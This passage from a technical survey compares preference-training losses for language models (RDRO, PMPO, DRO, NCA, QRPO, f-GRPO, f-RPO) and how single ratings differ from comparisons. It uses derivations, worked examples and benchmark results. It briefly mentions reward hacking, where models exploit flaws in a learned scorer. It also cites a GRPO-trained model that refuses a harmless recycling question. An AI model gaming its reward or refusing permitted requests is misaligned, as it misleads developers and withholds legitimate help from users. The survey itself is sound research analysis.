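In RDRO, no weight can exceed 1 in magnitude. Training raises a liked output's probability only until it reaches $1/\alpha$ times its probability in the reference model. Above that point, even a like lowers it. Gradient clipping can't replace bounded weights, because it shrinks an oversized update after a few extreme samples may already have set its direction. However, like BCO, RDRO is sensitive to mistaken likes.

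Takahashi and colleagues tracked training on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RDRO's gradients could be larger than those of stabilised DDRO or KTO, but they didn't explode. Stabilised DDRO moved both liked and disliked outputs much further from their reference probabilities.

### How much better is the bound?

For RDRO, Takahashi and colleagues prove that the expected squared error is at most

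$$\frac{2}{\alpha\mu}\Big[\inf_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta) + 4C\big\{\alpha\,\mathcal{R}_N + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R}_M\big\}\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bregman loss with its constants included, so its lowest value is zero if the model family contains $p^+$. The number $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of $f$, and $C$ measures how steeply the loss can change with the ratio. $\mathcal{R}_N$ and $\mathcal{R}_M$ measure how well the model family can fit random noise on $N$ likes and $M$ dislikes, and usually shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ and $1/\sqrt M$. DDRO's bound shrinks at the same rate, but its leading factor is $2(1-\alpha)^2/(\alpha^2 m^2\mu)$, where $m$ is the smallest probability that $p^+$ gives to any output it can produce. In the example $m = 0.1$, so the factor is $200/\mu$ for DDRO and $4/\mu$ for RDRO. For text with $m = 10^{-40}$, DDRO's factor would be $2 \times 10^{80}/\mu$, while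 RDRO's would still be $4/\mu$.

Most of this contrast comes from a loose step in the DDRO proof. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is at least $\alpha p^+$,

$$|g_\theta - g^*| = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,|\pi_\theta - p^+|}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi_\theta\,p^+} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,|\pi_\theta - p^+|,$$

and using this inequality removes $m$ from the leading factor, which falls to $2/\mu$ in the example. RDRO keeps an advantage through $\mu$ and $C$. The curvature of $f$ at a ratio $u$ is $1/(u + u^2)$, so $\mu$ is 1/6 if ratios go up to 2, 1/42 if they go up to 6, and about a millionth if they reach 1,000.

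Small probabilities are also a problem for RDRO's proof. The true ratio is capped, but $\mu$ and $C$ also depend on the model's ratio, which must stay below some limit and away from zero. The proof also treats a change in the ratio as equal to the change in the model's probability, although dividing by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the change in the ratio far larger for any long text. The bounded weights are therefore a better reason to prefer RDRO than the convergence bound.

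### When the reference model is not a mixture

The mixture assumption does most of the work in both methods, and it fails if the rated outputs came from somewhere else. Suppose the likes and dislikes are as before, but the reference model gives A, B and C a third each. The data still lead RDRO to the ratios 1.71, 1 and 0.29, because it computes them from the likes and dislikes. Multiplying by the wrong reference probabilities gives

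$$\pi_\theta \approx (0.571,\ 0.333,\ 0.095)$$

instead of $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$. Unstabilised DDRO has the same optimum. More data wouldn't help, so neither method is consistent here.

The error is small because the uniform model happens to be close to the true mixture. The second prompt from the KLDO comparison is harder. There, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. The ratios times these probabilities sum to 1.63 instead of 1, so the model can't match the ratios and the normaliser reappears. RDRO's loss is then lowest at about $(0.919,\ 0.075,\ 0.006)$. This raises A's probability, while matching the liked samples would require lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6.

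Both papers tested their methods on data of this kind, using UltraFeedback and similar collections in which other models wrote most of the answers. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail on their datasets but report that RDRO performs well anyway. They also found that the choice of $\alpha$ had little effect on the results. This is reassuring for developers, but it suggests that the benchmarks don't measure how closely a model matches $p^+$.

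Even when the rated outputs come from the reference model, RDRO can miss the distribution of liked outputs, $p^+$, if some prompts earn more likes than others. In the earlier example, the reference model gives a good output 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one. If users like 73% of good outputs and 27% of bad ones, the like rate is 68% on the easy prompt and 32% on the hard one. With $\alpha$ set to the average like rate, 0.5, and equally many ratings on each prompt, RDRO's optimum produces a good output 96% of the time on the easy prompt, which matches $p^+$. On the hard prompt it does so 38% of the time, although good outputs make up only 23% of the likes, so RDRO misses its target there, in a direction that happens to favour good outputs.

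Takahashi and colleagues suggest training a small model to estimate a separate $\alpha(x)$ for each prompt. Developers using data from a product's logs would also have to reweight the samples, because both papers assume that likes and dislikes cover the same prompts equally often. Under the mixture assumption, the data determine $\alpha$, so developers can't choose it freely, although Takahashi and colleagues describe it as a regulariser because a larger value keeps the model closer to its reference.

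Another option is to sample from the reference model and ignore the dislikes. In *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) train image generators with the classifier loss that RDRO starts from, using real images as the positive samples and the reference model's own images as the negative ones. They prove that the optimum is the distribution of the positive samples, and the proof doesn't require a mixture. Applied to the likes in the example, this method would give $(0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$ with the uniform reference model too. However, it requires generating samples and loses whatever the dislikes could have added.

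### Is imitation the right goal?

A model that matches $p^+$ still produces things people dislike. If the mixture assumption holds, the chance that users like an output is $\alpha p^+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is 86% for A, 50% for B and 14% for C. The share of outputs that users would like is then:

| Model | A | B | C | Liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 50% |
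| Liked samples, $p^+$ | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 68% |
| KLDO and BCO, $\beta = 1$ | 0.854 | 0.122 | 0.024 | 80% |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 86% |

The argument for matching $p^+$ is that ratings are an imperfect guide, and a model that always gives the top-rated answer has lost its variety. But $p^+$ is a poor target if only likes matter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that matching a target distribution is a stricter and more natural goal than maximising reward, since a high average reward can hide this loss of variety. Some methods that learn from pairs have similar targets. The one in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) aims to imitate the distribution of winning responses.

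A developer can also move the model only part of the way from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $p^+$, the distribution of the positive samples. Zheng and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by a factor $\beta$ and show that, for a suitable weighting of the two loss terms, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-1/\beta}\,(p^+)^{1/\beta}$. Setting $\beta$ above 1 gives a distribution between the two, while a value below 1 overshoots $p^+$. In the example, $\beta = 0.5$ gives $(0.758,\ 0.221,\ 0.021)$, and users would like 76% of the samples. Training to $p^+$, collecting new ratings of that model's outputs and training again would lead to the same distribution as $\beta = 0.5$, provided users keep the same standards.

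No value of $\beta$ helps when users like answers of very different quality equally often. Suppose a reference model gives a brilliant answer 1% of the time, an adequate one 49% and a bad one 50%, and users like the first two equally often and the third never. The liked answers are then 2% brilliant and 98% adequate, and so are the answers of a model that matches $p^+$. Overshooting doesn't change the ratio of 49 adequate answers to 1 brilliant one, because both kinds are equally likely to be liked. To favour the brilliant answer, the loss would need ratings that record how good each answer is.

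## What changes when the rating is a score?

Suppose a reference model answers a prompt in four ways, each a quarter of the time, and users give these answers 5, 4, 3 and 1 stars. KTO and BCO accept only likes and dislikes, so the developer has to choose a cut-off. If 4 stars or more counts as a like, KTO lowers the probability of the 3-star answer. If 3 stars is enough, KTO raises it, and with the same strength at the start of training, although no user has changed their mind. The cut-off also changes the distribution of liked answers, which DDRO and RDRO try to match:

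| What counts as a like | 5 stars | 4 stars | 3 stars | 1 star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| No cut-off, reward = stars, $\beta = 1$ | 0.657 | 0.242 | 0.089 | 0.012 |

The last row is the tilted reference model $\pi^*$, with the number of stars as the reward. It separates all four answers, which no single cut-off can do. But it assumes that the step from 1 star to 2 counts as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that raters use the whole scale in the same way. With a cut-off, raters only need to agree on one point of the scale.

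The cut-off between likes and dislikes can be calculated from the scores instead of fixed in advance. To get labels for KTO, Richemond and colleagues counted a score as a like if it was above the average of its batch, so a 3-star answer could be a like in one batch and a dislike in the next. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate baseline for each prompt, typically the average reward for that prompt. This accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, but it requires several outputs per prompt and labels some good answers to easy prompts as dislikes.

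### Weighting the likelihood by the reward

The most direct way to keep the score is ordinary supervised training in which better outputs count for more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RW}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Since $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is the tilted model $\pi^*$, this loss is equivalent to supervised training on samples from $\pi^*$. It therefore minimises the forward KL from $\pi^*$ to the trained model, whereas RLHF minimises the reverse KL.

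With several outputs per prompt, one can estimate $Z(x)$ by dividing each weight by the sum of that prompt's weights. With one output per prompt, this division would make every weight 1 and lose the information in the score. But here one can leave $Z(x)$ out. This multiplies the loss on a prompt by $Z(x)$, which changes how much the prompt counts but not which model is best for it. In the earlier example, $Z$ was 6.75 on the easy prompt and 1.64 on the hard one, so the easy prompt would count about four times as much. This error is milder than the wrong targets that a shared constant causes in BCO.

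The weights are a bigger problem. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an output with reward 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with reward 0, so a handful of samples dominate training. The weights are also never negative, so a bad output loses probability only because others gain it. The outputs have to come from the reference model, since otherwise the loss reweights the distribution of whoever wrote them. Abdolmaleki and colleagues note that researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains on recorded behaviour, often got better results with weights of 0 and 1 than with graded ones. With weights of 0 and 1, the loss reduces to supervised training on the liked outputs.

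### Learning from dislikes alone

Abdolmaleki and colleagues wanted to use the dislikes without changing the target. If the reference model's own outputs receive the ratings, then the liked distribution is $p^+ = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,P(\text{like})/Z$, where $Z$ is now the share of outputs that people like. Replacing $P(\text{like})$ with $1 - P(\text{dislike})$ and rearranging gives an objective that contains no likes at all:

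$$\max_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

The penalty is the forward KL from the reference model to the trained one, so it protects the outputs that nobody disliked.

The result depends heavily on $\beta$ in the three-output example, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} = (0.35, 0.3, 0.35)$ and $p^- = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$. Up to a constant, the objective is the sum of $(\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - p^-)\log\pi_\theta$ over the outputs. With $\beta = 2$, the three coefficients are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the best model is exactly $p^+$, even though training uses no likes. With $\beta = 1$, the coefficient of C is −0.25, so the objective keeps improving as C's probability falls towards zero, and the model collapses. With $\beta = 4$, the best model is about $(0.43, 0.30, 0.27)$, still close to the reference.

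The correct $\beta$ is 1 divided by the share of outputs that people dislike. The derivation gives a separate value for each prompt, but the method, PMPO, uses one value for all of them. Experiments that trained on dislikes alone normally used $\beta = 2$. Most of the PMPO experiments sampled four outputs and labelled the worse two as dislikes, so the share was always one half and 2 was the correct value. In a product's logs the share would vary, so one constant again could not be right for every prompt. A prompt on which users dislike 10% of answers, for example, would need $\beta = 10$.

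PMPO can also combine both kinds of rating. With $w$ as the weight on likes, it maximises

$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big] - (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\log\pi_\theta\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

Setting $w = 1$ needs no KL term. In simulated control tasks, the choice of $\beta$ made little difference at that setting, but training on dislikes alone failed unless $\beta$ was above 1. The experiment closest to logged ratings was a robot-stacking task in which each recorded situation had at most one like or dislike. Imitating all the recordings earned a reward of 24. Adding only the likes raised it to 26, adding only the dislikes raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The team concede that they built this dataset to make the effect strong.

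They also trained Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model to label the better and worse half of each group of outputs. Training with either label alone improved the reward, and using both improved it fastest, about as fast as DPO. The combined version was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. In these experiments, PMPO used the scores only to sort the outputs into two groups.

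### A value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues keep the score as a number. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), uses least squares to fit the score as the log-ratio reward plus $V_\varphi(x)$, the output of the second network that learns $\beta\log Z(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)}\left[\left(r - V_\varphi(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

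Unlike KTO, this loss gives every sample's log-ratio reward a target, $r - V_\varphi(x)$. The gradient is zero at the target, and above it the loss pushes the reward back down, even for a 5-star answer.

The loss has only one optimum, $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$ and $V = \beta\log Z$, if the data cover every output that the reference model can produce. A loss of zero requires $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/e^{V/\beta}$ on every output, and since the probabilities must sum to one, $V$ must equal $\beta\log Z$. The loss therefore needs no extra term to link the two networks.

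This argument fails, however, when each prompt has only one rated answer. If that answer has 4 stars, setting $V = 4$ fits the rating perfectly without any change to the generative model. A value network that memorised every rating would therefore leave the generative model nothing to learn. DRO works on such data only because the value network has to generalise. If it predicts 3 based on similar prompts, training can fit the extra star only by making this answer more probable. The DRO experiments used UltraFeedback, which has several scored answers per prompt and is therefore an easier case than the one-answer logs DRO is meant for.

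With PaLM 2, another language model, as the judge, DRO's answers beat KTO's 63.4% of the time on a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% of the time on one with 3 billion. KTO was given only whether each score was above or below the batch average, so the comparison is partly between scores and thresholded scores. An ablation on the smaller model suggests that the value network accounts for only part of the gain. In shorter runs, replacing the network with one value for the whole batch reduced DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%, but KTO reached only 67.5% even after full training. The win rate fell below 58% when the value network shared parameters with the generative model, so the two need to be separate.

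### Several scored answers to one prompt

A developer with $K$ scored answers to the same prompt can estimate $Z(x)$ from those answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, turn the scores into weights $w_i = e^{r_i/\tau}/\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best answer, and offer two losses. With $\hat r_i$ as the log-ratio reward of answer $i$, they are

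$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K w_i\,\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^K\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac1K\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big].$$

InfoNCA extends DPO, and the normaliser cancels in the same way. With two answers, as $\tau$ approaches zero, the winner's weight approaches 1 and the loss approaches DPO's. At $\tau = 1$, a 5-star answer gets a weight of 0.73 against a 4-star answer and 0.98 against a 1-star answer, whereas DPO treats both wins the same.

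Like the classifier from which RDRO starts, NCA learns to classify each answer separately as coming from $\pi^*$ or from the reference model. For the answers with 5, 4, 3 and 1 stars, the weights at $\tau = 1$ are the probabilities in the last row of the first table. NCA raises the probability of an answer whose weight is above $1/K$, here 0.25, and lowers the others. The 4-star answer's weight is close to 0.25, so its probability barely changes at the start. The optimum is $\hat r_i = \log(K w_i)$, which in this example gives exactly $\pi^*$ if $\beta = 1$. With one answer per prompt, $w_1$ is 1 whatever the score, so the optimum is $\hat r = 0$ and the model learns nothing.

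"Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards" compares two methods that train on scores, InfoNCA and NCA, with DPO, which trains on pairs. The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback dataset, where GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt. On MT-bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, InfoNCA scored 7.63 and NCA 7.52, compared with 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO on all six possible pairs. Human judges preferred InfoNCA to one-pair DPO 56.9% of the time and NCA to one-pair DPO 59.4% of the time, but they also preferred DPO with three pairs per prompt to the one-pair version 58.1% of the time. Much of the benefit seems to come from using all the answers instead of discarding half of them.

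NCA's fixed level helps more clearly with likelihood displacement. In training on paired solutions to reasoning problems, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred solutions, while NCA raised it. A larger Mixtral model's average score on reasoning, coding and mathematics tests fell from 56.3 to 50.1 with DPO and rose to 57.9 with NCA.

### Quantile rewards

Rare outputs with high rewards dominate the normaliser, which makes it hard to estimate from samples. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. Their method, QRPO, instead replaces the reward by one whose normaliser they can calculate. The new reward is the share of the reference model's outputs that score no higher:

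$$q(x,y) = P_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big).$$

If ties are negligible, $q$ is uniform between 0 and 1 over the reference model's outputs, whatever the prompt. The normaliser is then an elementary integral,

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big),$$

and the loss is DRO's squared error with a known constant in place of the value network:

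$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(q(x,y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so an answer that scores higher than 77% of the reference model's outputs should keep its probability. The best answer should become 10 times as probable, and a median answer should become 7% as probable as before. The result is close to sampling 11 answers from the reference model and keeping the best.

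The same constant now works for every prompt because QRPO has removed the differences between prompts from the reward itself. This also removes information about how far apart the ratings are, so QRPO changes probabilities by the same factors whether the reference model's answers to a prompt range from 1 to 5 stars or from 4.8 to 4.9. Star ratings also produce many ties. If half the answers get 5 stars and half get 3, the formula requires the 5-star answers to become 10 times as probable, but their total probability can at most double. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for rewards with few possible values, which computes the normaliser from the frequency of each value.

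QRPO estimates $q$ by generating 1 to 20 answers per prompt from the reference model before training and scoring them with a reward model or a program. With one such answer, the estimate is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high and 0 if not, which turns the score back into a like or dislike with a random cut-off. But the chance of a 1 is exactly $q$, so the errors can average out over many prompts, and one reference answer was enough for QRPO's results on Magpie-Air, one of the two chat datasets. When the reference model had also written the training answers, more reference answers kept improving the results.

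The team trained 225 models with each method. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. SimPO is a DPO variant that averages log-probabilities over the answer's length. REBEL fits the difference between two answers' log-ratio rewards to the difference between their scores.

| Model and data | QRPO | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
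| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

QRPO was clearly ahead on Llama and about level with SimPO on Mistral. On LeetCode programming problems, with the share of passed tests as the score, QRPO improved the model from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%. The study didn't include KTO or DRO, so it doesn't show which single-score method is best.

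Discarding the scores can leave a model biased towards long answers. In one comparison, the reward model had been trained not to favour length, but DPO and SimPO, which saw only which answer had the higher score, still produced models that did. QRPO and REBEL, which use the scores themselves, largely avoided this. REBEL trains on pairs, so the benefit probably came from using the size of the scores rather than from training on one output at a time.

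### Likes and dislikes from fresh samples

All these methods can train on stored outputs, whereas reinforcement learning generates new ones during training. A common reinforcement learning method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. Haldar and colleagues replaced GRPO's update with one built on the f-divergence loss FDO and called the result f-GRPO.

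They construct FDO's liked and disliked distributions from the reward, with $\mu(x)$ as the current model's average reward on the prompt:

$$p^+(y \mid x) \propto \big[r(x,y) - \mu(x)\big]_+\,e^{r(x,y)}, \qquad p^-(y \mid x) \propto \big[\mu(x) - r(x,y)\big]_+\,e^{-r(x,y)}.$$

The bracket $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, so the average score is the cut-off, and the score sets the weight on each side of it. For the answers with 5, 4, 3 and 1 stars, the average is 3.25. The liked distribution puts 86% of its probability on the 5-star answer and 14% on the 4-star one, and the disliked distribution puts almost 99% on the 1-star answer.

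The samples come from the current model, so the loss corrects for how often that model produces each answer. It gives answer $i$ in a group a weight proportional to $e^{\pm r_i}/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)$, then multiplies that weight by how many standard deviations the answer's rating is from the group's average. For long text, this correction can make the weights very uneven. If two equally good answers have log-probabilities of −100 and −110, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first.

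Haldar and colleagues prove that, with infinitely large groups, each round of f-GRPO estimates a divergence between the distributions of above-average and below-average answers. This is less informative than it was for stored ratings, because no answer can be both above and below average. The distributions never overlap, and their total variation is always 1. The more useful result is that, with a suitable link function, each round's ideal model produces only answers that were above average in the round before. The average reward therefore rises every round until the model gives only answers with the highest possible reward. In GRPO's ideal model, below-average answers become less probable but never disappear.

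The guarantee holds for any $\beta$, so in the limit the penalty for drifting from the reference model no longer restrains f-GRPO. This is desirable if a program checks the answers, but with a learned reward it encourages reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards through flaws in the scorer.

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, three training sets and six divergences. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the experiments tested training on fresh samples but not on graded scores. By average rank across five benchmarks, f-GRPO beat GRPO in 30 of the 36 combinations of model, training set and divergence, tied in one and lost in five. The margins were mostly small. After training on the LIMR dataset, the smaller model solved 60.6% of the MATH500 problems with GRPO and 61.2% to 61.9% with f-GRPO, compared with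 25.7% before training.

### Combining fresh samples with stored ratings

Haldar and colleagues also propose f-HAL, a hybrid loss for rewards that can't be trusted completely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-HAL}} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDO}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-GRPO}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The hybrid's first term uses stored likes and dislikes, and its second uses rewards on fresh samples. The hybrid provably estimates a divergence between mixtures of the two kinds of data. The average reward also provably ends above the reference model's if, as the reward increases, the liked distribution never falls and the disliked one never rises.

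They tested it on safety training, using the compliance-refusal data from their earlier work and a learned reward model. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the total score below averages measures of resistance to harmful requests and general ability. GRPO scored 38.2.

| Divergence | Stored ratings only (FDO) | Hybrid, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Fresh samples only (f-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger | 56.9 | 56.2 | 45.1 |
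| Jensen-Shannon | 53.0 | 56.8 | 46.1 |
| KL | 51.2 | 53.3 | 40.2 |
| Pearson $\chi^2$ | 66.1 | 62.3 | 54.6 |
| Reverse KL | 63.9 | 66.3 | 47.7 |
| Total variation | 58.5 | 64.3 | 37.0 |

The hybrid beat f-GRPO every time, but it beat training on the stored ratings alone with only four of the six divergences on this model and two of the six on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ratings clearly offset the harm from the learned reward, but the evidence that fresh samples add anything to the ratings is much weaker.

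The researchers attribute GRPO's poor results to reward hacking. In their example, the smaller GRPO model refuses to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, while the hybrid answers normally. But blanket refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the larger GRPO model still complied with 62% of the harmful requests in one set of adversarial prompts. The learned reward may have been a poor guide to safety.

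### Rankings from scores

When a prompt has several graded outputs but the scale is unreliable, a developer can keep the order and discard the numbers. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend FDO to this case. For $k$ answers ranked from best to worst, their loss, f-RPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{f\text{-RPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} a_i\left[g(\hat r_i) - \sum_{j=i+1}^{k} b_{ij}\,f^*\big(g(\hat r_j)\big)\right],$$

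where $a_i$ is proportional to $k - i$ and $b_{ij}$ to $j - i$, and each set of weights sums to one. An answer in the middle of the ranking counts partly as a like and partly as a dislike. With four answers, the total weights are:

| Rank | Weight as a like | Weight as a dislike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 |

No cut-off is necessary, but scores of 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 1 give the same weights as scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1. At the optimum, a better answer provably never has a lower log-ratio reward than a worse one. The better answer can still have a lower probability if the reference model gives the worse answer a much higher probability and $\beta$ is too large.

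The f-RPO experiments used models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and five answers per prompt, which a reward model had scored and sorted. One test measured how well a model's probabilities reproduced the correct order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match. For the smallest model, it was 0.03 before training and 0.100 after DPO on pairs. PL-DPO, an extension of DPO to rankings, reached 0.113, while f-RPO reached 0.149 with total variation and 0.165 with reverse KL. PL-DPO used the same rankings as f-RPO, so most of f-RPO's improvement over pairwise DPO came from the new loss. Longer rankings helped f-RPO further. The original scores were available, but none of the methods tested used them, so the experiments can't show what information is lost when scores are replaced with rankings.

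### What each method needs

| Method | Rated outputs per prompt | Additional requirement | Treatment of $Z(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted likelihood | one or more | outputs from the reference model | only changes how much each prompt counts |
| PMPO | one or more | outputs from the reference model | one $\beta$ for all prompts |
| DRO | one, preferably several | a value network | learned for each prompt |
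| InfoNCA | several | none | cancels |
| NCA | several | none | estimated from the scored outputs |
| QRPO | one | a scorer, and generation before training | known exactly |
| f-GRPO | a group | a scorer, and generation throughout training | no correction |
| f-HAL | a group, plus stored ratings | as for f-GRPO | no correction |
| f-RPO | several, ranked | none | no correction |

A product's logs usually contain one rating per prompt, which rules out InfoNCA, NCA and f-RPO. DRO can use such logs directly, and so can PMPO and reward-weighted likelihood if the reference model generated the outputs. QRPO and f-GRPO need scores for outputs that no user has seen. Unless a program can check those outputs, the developer must first train a scorer on the ratings, and the scorer's mistakes affect the generative model. QRPO limits the harm because each output's target probability is at most about $1/\beta$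 times its original probability, while the ideal model for f-GRPO has no such limit.

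## What do single ratings tell, and where do they mislead?

A dislike can show that an output is unacceptable, which a comparison cannot record. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators to compare pairs of chatbot answers and let them choose "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. They then left these judgments out of the data.

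The same gap appears in the reward models they trained. One model learned from helpfulness ratings between 0 and 4 and gives scores on roughly that scale, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. Another finished its training on comparisons and gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on a test set. A score of −5 from this model means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

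Comparisons pick up differences that are too small for a rating scale. When two answers in this dataset had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons also don't depend on how strictly each person rates. Suppose one rater gives two answers 4 and 3 stars and a stricter one gives them 2 and 1. Both prefer the first answer, but if 3 or more stars count as a like, the first rater likes both answers and the stricter one likes neither.

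### Do ratings predict comparisons?

Ratings of two answers don't reliably predict which one wins a direct comparison. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the ratings into rankings, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. These rankings differed from the direct comparisons in 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

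| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Equal ratings, but a winner in the comparison | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Different ratings, but a tie in the comparison | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one in 66% of the human pairs and 62% of the GPT-3.5 pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance. But people also disagree with each other. In a separate check, a fourth annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half a match.

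People may also pay attention to different things when they rate answers than when they compare them. In one example, annotators who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The way people judged answers also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and to 45.1% with the comparisons model. When they rated each answer instead, the win rate rose by 5 points with the ratings model and 4.3 with the comparisons model. That difference is too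 small to show that the ratings model was better, but a benchmark based on comparisons may favour models trained on comparisons.

Later studies found closer agreement, though under easier conditions. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference between them. But their annotators saw both answers while rating, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair. A user who rates one answer in a chat has no second answer to compare it with, and there are no other ratings to average out the user's mistakes.

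*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and later compared pairs of them. The experts' rankings agreed more when based on comparisons (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than on ratings (0.697). Each expert's average rating fell between 2.30 and 3.65, a wide spread given that they could consult reference paintings for the different ratings. The comparisons took 108 hours and the ratings 7, mainly because there were 12 times as many comparisons. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the numbers of judgements were equal.

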